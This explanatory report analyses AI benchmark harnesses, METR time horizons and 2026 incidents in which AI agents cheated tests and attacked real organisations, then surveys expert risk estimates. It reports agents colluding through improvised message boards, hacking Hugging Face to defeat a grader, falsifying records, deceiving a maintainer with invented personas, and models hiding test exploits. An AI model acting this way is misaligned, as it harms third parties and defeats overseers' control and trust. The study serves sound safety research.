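The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" in the harness that preserved its working state, and 34 points lower with the maximum setting in the standard harness.

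Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because every model has the same equipment. The other harness is more informative about what a customer could do with Astra, since customers can use the same features. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, did this when they set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's 7.8%.

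Even the higher score does not settle whether the test measures what it is meant to measure (its construct validity). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra had human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, but much of people's work has neither.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score on a benchmark is hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to solve this with the time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on the time skilled humans take to do it. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

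METR first has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes. Anyone who quotes a horizon without the success rate has left out half of the measurement.

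The horizon describes success on METR's tasks, which are mostly programming. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person two hours. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on having enough tasks near the difficulty at which the model starts to fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were passing most of it.

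METR (2026) found a further problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same kind of harness. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

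METR had to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes a long task in six of eight attempts but cheats in four of those six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 25%. If it counts as success, the rate is 75%. If METR discards the runs with cheating, two passes and two failures remain, and the rate is 50%. If the model cheated in every attempt, discarding those runs would leave no evidence about the task.

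For Sol, these choices changed the whole result:

| How METR counts a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates vary so widely because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Counting cheating as success leaves so few failures on those tasks that the curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond any task METR tested. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks, and the upper limit is then more than five years of full-time work.

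The usual rule is reasonable if the claim is that Sol will do the work as asked. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could underestimate Sol's ability. The 270-hour figure credits Sol with software it never wrote. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The intervals don't cover all the uncertainty. Each one assumes a particular scoring rule, which is why the usual interval ends at 40 hours although another rule gives more than 270. METR also treats the human times as exactly known, even though it averages the times of people who succeeded, often from few attempts, and uses an estimate where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis whose author had AI write nearly all the code, drops that assumption. Allowing for uncertainty in the human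 times widened the intervals by 14%, and taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

A systematic error in the human times could matter more. If they were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the trend too.

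METR has since moved towards longer, messier tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's newest tests of skills that matter for AI research and warned that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Training and testing both work best where a computer can check the answer, so a benchmark made of checkable tasks will tend to overstate what the models can do.

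### From test scores to finished work

One way to avoid this bias is to measure what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

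The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on developers who already knew their code extremely well, so we can infer little from it about novices or today's models. The developers also misjudged their own speed, and people using newer tools probably make the same mistake. That is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people report how much AI helps them.

METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025. Developers who had also been in the first trial now appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks they most wanted it for. This probably hid some of the benefit. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore poor evidence about the present, and the evidence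 for a speed-up is imprecise.

Faster coding need not lead to much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it. These steps would delay even a perfect programmer, so the gap does not prove that the models are weak. But a measured gain in coding cannot be treated as a measure of the gain in useful products.

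AI companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so even these figures don't measure the models' progress alone.

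In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam says he thinks extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can do reliably. He estimates that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The extrapolations give roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

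Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would be three or four times too long. Part of the remaining gap may be an error in the extrapolation, since Naam compares workplace data with extrapolated horizons rather than with a direct test of the same models. His evidence is strong against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI will do unaided. It is weaker against the claim that AI is improving fast, because OpenAI's own success rates on these longer tasks at least doubled between March and October.

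METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR cautioned that its measure uses easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real gain. Anthropic staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the conclusion.

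### When tests miss what a system can do

Tests can understate what an AI system can do. Sceptics mostly worry about tests that overstate it, but understating can be the worse error when judging whether a model is dangerous. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because the testers did not bring the ability out. A vague prompt, a missing tool or too little time can all hide an ability that a better test would reveal.

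GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, which said the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the test harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. As the record grew longer, Sol also could no longer see its earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern.

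These failures come from the testers' choices, but a model could also do badly on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as a result. If a model recognises a test, there is less reason to assume that it will behave the same way elsewhere, although it will not necessarily underperform on the test.

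Testers can look for deliberate underperformance in the reasoning a model writes down as it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI-assisted review of this reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5, after which METR judged such underperformance unlikely. The check works only if models write down what drives their behaviour. When METR tested Sol a year later, it saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. But it said a future model with a much cleaner record might worry it more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

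Outside testers rarely have the time or access to settle such doubts. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. OpenAI had to approve the post about Sol, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Tests of this size can reveal unnoticed abilities, but they are weak evidence that an ability is absent.

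### Which claims deserve confidence

Claims that a system can do a particular thing deserve the most confidence, provided someone has watched it do so on a new problem and checked the result. One such success is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot do it, but it does not show how often the system succeeds, which matters more for most practical uses.

We can also be fairly sure that the leading models of late 2026 are much better than those of 2025 at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. This does not depend on any one benchmark. Epoch's corrections left the ranking of models much the same, Astra far outscored Sol in the same harness, and success rates rose on OpenAI's real tasks as well as on tests. We are less sure of the exact pace, and we know much less about progress in work that requires judgement.

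Precise estimates of capability deserve much less trust. Sol's estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, for example, would change more than twentyfold under a different scoring rule. METR could still conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models and would not fully automate AI research, because it also had other benchmark scores and the long-term trend as evidence. An unreliable estimate can still support a decision if any value in the plausible range would lead to the same decision.

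The least certain claims are broad ones, such as that AI reasons like a scientist or can replace a profession, and claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. Even if a model scores highly in biology, it takes a trial with real novices to find out whether it would help them in a laboratory. Before concluding from a low score that the model would not help, testers need to have tried hard to get its best performance and have good reason to think it was not deliberately underperforming.

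## What does misbehaviour by AI agents show about loss of control?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills. People close to these incidents interpret them differently. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI case calls it a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

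The worry behind both readings is loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. People arguing about it often conflate three claims: that an AI system can act against its instructions, that it does so at a certain rate, and that it has a lasting disposition to do so.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare a misbehaving AI system with a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. A film of one such call proves that the player makes wrong calls. To estimate how often, someone has to count all the player's calls, right and wrong. To show that the player cheats, they would also need to find, say, that the mistakes nearly always favour the player.

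One well-documented run can show that an AI agent has misbehaved, provided the instructions were clear and the agent broke them. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need the number of runs and a description of the conditions. To get evidence that the agent is disposed to misbehave, they have to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour continues when the task is solvable or nothing in the prompt hints at cheating. They also have to separate disposition from ability, because a model that lies well when told to may never lie otherwise.

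### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is the best documented. In early July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on a test in which each was supposed to work alone and break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

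The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks had no solution of the required kind, and many agents with impossible tasks tried to fool the automatic marker instead. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked. An AI tool sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the marker in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89, and a wish to help fellow agents in 21. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully. The attack was unnecessary, because the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, and OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to defeat into its version of the test.

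Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. This contradicted a Fortune (2026) account from a month earlier, which suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

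The Hugging Face incident is enough to show that AI agents can try to work around a rule they were given. The instructions allowed only one way of breaking in, and the agents discussed that rule at length while trying to get round it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were misaligned with the assigned tasks.

The rate is much less clear. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. But 700 attackers would be at most 3.5% of the 20,000 or more agents overall. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company, because these agents recruited one another.

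There is also some evidence that the agents were disposed to misbehave in this way. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that agents had been misusing to communicate, which erased their messages. By late on 8 July, new agents had set up two more message boards, and the agent that set up the second was unaware of the first. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

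When fresh agents repeat a behaviour and training offers a plausible cause, it is reasonable to conclude that these models tend to cheat together on hard tests. This evidence doesn't establish what they would do in other settings. To show that the agents have a lasting disposition, researchers would need to answer three questions that were outside the investigation's agreed scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

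### Real targets mistaken for fake ones

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that, across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

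These runs are weak evidence that models act against instructions, because the models had been asked to attack something and, for most of each run, treated the real systems as part of the exercise. What they did after seeing signs that the targets were real is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing harmful software would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

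Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic was judging its own products, although it was arranging for METR to review the records. Even if it is right about the models' goals, a mistaken model can do as much damage as a disobedient one. But mistakes have different remedies from disobedience, and a clearer prompt and a closed network might have prevented all three incidents.

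### Ten runs in 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

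AISI had allowed the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone, so their actions were unsanctioned but, unlike those of OpenAI's agents, did not break an explicit rule. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of action "genie behavior". The label fits an agent that does what it was asked by means its owner would never have approved.

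Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, suppose that every run had the same true chance r of going wrong and that no run affected another. A standard 95% interval then contains every value of r for which

|10/122 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/122)

The square root is the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate, and chance alone would put the observed share within 1.96 times that distance 95% of the time. The interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. If the true rate were 3%, we would expect three or four bad runs, and ten would be surprising.

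Neither assumption holds. Some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. If this overlap left only as much information as 61 independent runs would give, the interval would widen to roughly 3.6–17.8%. The models also behaved very differently. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run and Mythos 5 took all the others, which implies this breakdown:

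| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. With twice as many runs of Mythos 5, it would probably have been higher, even if every model had behaved the same way. The figure for the other five models was zero, but 44 clean runs are also compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

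The interval accounts only for chance, not for the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so 8.2% is not an estimate for the products that companies sell. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that no permitted solution existed. Easier tasks might have produced no incidents, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The interval also does not apply to models that AISI did not test, including later ones.

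Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's. Much of the gap must come from differences in the tests and in what each organisation counted. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins, mostly in tests that were meant to be closed. Quoting either number as the rate at which AI agents go rogue leaves out the conditions that produced it.

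### The lesson of the signing apes

A year before these incidents, Summerfield and colleagues at AISI warned that people were reading too much into tests of AI misbehaviour. They examined research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words as people do. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but after recording every exchange and counting the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a repeated demand for an orange. The evidence fitted equally well with the animals simply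 signing until they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in research on scheming. One is reliance on anecdotes, such as the well-known story in which GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site and operated it for GPT-4, which could not browse the web.

Critics also say that many studies lack a control condition. In one study, researchers told models to underperform on dangerous questions, and the models did. That may show only that models follow instructions.

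Their third complaint is that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. If a model is told both to finish its sums and to shut down, and it sometimes finishes the sums, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Nobody would be alarmed if similarly mixed instructions led a model to waver between two desserts.

Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments have not shown the models to have. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor would do offstage.

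The criticised researchers have some good replies. Evan Hubinger, who worked on an Anthropic study in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee, said that his team had always stated prominently that the set-up was artificial, and that researchers are not necessarily to blame when others misread their work. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* also quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who felt that the critique grouped his work with weaker studies. He has a point, since Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise the control condition in his best-known experiment. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, finds the core recommendations hard to argue against and suspects that the real disagreement is about how far they apply.

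Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that the stakes are so high that researchers should accept any sign of scheming. They say the importance of an outcome should not change how anyone reads the evidence for it. This seems right about how strongly to believe a claim. A family may leave the house when it smells smoke, but the value of the house does not make the smell stronger evidence of fire. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because chimpanzees were not rapidly becoming more capable while scientists argued about them.

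### Which complaints survive

The complaint about contrived stories applies much less to these incidents. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a scenario to tempt agents into attacking Hugging Face, and AISI's agents tried to deceive real people. The settings were still unusual, with impossible tasks and safeguards turned off, but the experimenters did not choose the misbehaviour and then lead the models to it.

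The complaint about anecdotes is also somewhat weaker now. Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files as well as the agents' records, and AISI published the number of runs. This is closer to Terrace's method than to the story of the swan. But the public hears about incidents because something went wrong, so we can't use a collection of them to estimate how often agents misbehave.

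None of the three disclosures includes a controlled comparison, which remains a serious gap. Researchers would have to give the same agents solvable tasks under otherwise identical conditions to find out whether impossible tasks caused the attack. They would also have to run some agents without the message board to find out what it contributed. They could also add an explicit ban on contacting outsiders to half of AISI's runs.

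The incidents don't settle the theoretical question either. OpenAI's agents acted strategically and sometimes covertly, but their main goal was to pass their test. As with Nim, the mundane explanation is that training produced agents that try whatever might earn the reward. This explains most of what happened, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which might account for that.

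The complaint about mental language also applies to the investigation, because it inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to review it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that they had been misled by it.

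*Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that when researchers use automated searches to look for hidden intent, the behaviour they tell the detector to look for determines what they conclude. In the OpenAI case, a strict search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records. Earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

### From cheating on a test to losing control

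How much these events should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Anyone who thought AI agents would break clear rules only in staged experiments was wrong. Someone who already expected rule-breaking outside experiments has learned less, mainly that hundreds of agents can organise themselves within days and that almost none will consider telling a person.

How much these incidents should raise a reader's credence in catastrophe depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for disaster than in one that is not. A reader who began with a credence of 5% in a catastrophic loss of control should move to about 9.5% if the incidents were twice as likely in the dangerous world, and to about 5.9% if they were only 1.2 times as likely. A factor of ten would raise the credence to 34%, but a factor that large is hard to defend because people on both sides of the debate expected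 incidents like these, including Garfinkel, whose own credence in catastrophe was low. A modest increase therefore seems right for most readers, and a larger one for those who had thought such failures very unlikely.

Several more things would have to happen for these incidents to lead to a catastrophe. For one, the agents would have to misbehave in ordinary use, with safeguards on. AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did.

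Agents would also need goals that outlast the task. The case for expecting such goals still rests mostly on an argument about how models are trained, though it is a respectable one. Even Summerfield and colleagues accept that badly specified rewards can produce unwanted goals, that models learn from many human examples of deceit, and that agents already set themselves intermediate aims that nobody requested. None of this requires a single machine that suddenly becomes superior, as in the classic accident scenario.

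Next, for loss of control to occur, the agents would have to hide their activity from people. At OpenAI, at least 96 of the records contained falsified entries, but these were small trials aimed at the automatic marker, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to evade people. AISI's agent did try to deceive people and failed. These are early versions of the skill, and more capable models may be better at it.

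Finally, loss of control would require that people be unable to stop the agents. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Hugging Face cut off its attackers on 13 July, two days after the main attack began, but agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's systems over the following week. The incidents provide little evidence about whether agents would resist a determined attempt to shut them down. Most of the leading attackers at OpenAI stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.

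Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents tries to overthrow a government, depends on all of these steps and on far greater abilities. A reader can accept his account of the incident and still ask for separate evidence for each step. The most worrying new evidence would be an agent in ordinary use, with a solvable task and its safeguards on, that pursued an aim nobody had given it and concealed this from the people in charge.

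## Can experts and forecasters say how large the risk is?

Nobody has seen the later steps by which a misbehaving AI agent could lead to a catastrophe, so any estimate of the overall risk rests partly on judgement. Since 2022, researchers have collected such judgements from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1% in one group and 25% in another.

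### The main exercises

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants made their own forecasts, argued over them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the others will answer.

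Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians below. A catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Who answered | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
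| 29 or 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups were much closer on how to divide resources. FRI asked how they would split an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did this even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI. They may have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded compared with work on other dangers.

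AI Impacts asked many more people shorter questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Wording mattered even more for dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

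The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the tournament, in two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the estimates don't take that attack into account.

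The highest near-term figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided a total probability of 100% among five levels of harm. The top level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5%. Even assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts put five risks above 10% and none below 5%.

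Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into an overall risk, because they never asked about the total and the catastrophes would probably be linked. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were instead independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%.

The Delphi results also fit badly with those of FRI's panel. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel put the chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031 at one in four. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance than that to a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

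Some of the difference comes from the method. The Delphi figures include harm to rights and institutions, and the experts may have been thinking of losses that build up over five years rather than a single event. The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while FRI reports medians. The choice of experts probably matters too. They rated only the risks they specialised in, some had volunteered through a public form, and of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than AI experts in general. The study's ranking of risks is more useful than its percentages, which Saeri and colleagues describe as a summary of expert belief.

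Survey organisers can also misread the answers they collect. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, an early report from its panel, after a critic noticed that the institute had presented people's predictions about the panel's later verdict as plain probabilities.

### Why neither side persuaded the other

In the spring of 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who doubted that AI posed much existential risk and 11 who were very concerned about it. The aim was to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were all specialists, whom FRI found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because FRI chose the participants for their disagreement, the gap between 0.1% and 25% does not measure how opinion is spread among experts.

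The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

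Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and they agreed about more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

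These differences arose because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. For example, large mammals disappeared when humans reached new continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

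FRI asked both groups to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. If the event happens, they would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25%, because anyone who expected to become more worried should be more worried already. A good crux has two possible answers that would lead to very different estimates.

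One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR or a similar body would report that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Even if it does, most of the disagreement will remain in 2030. The sceptics said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would shift their views. The incidents of 2026 partly test that, but a sceptic could reasonably reply that the agents were mostly trying to score well rather than gain power.

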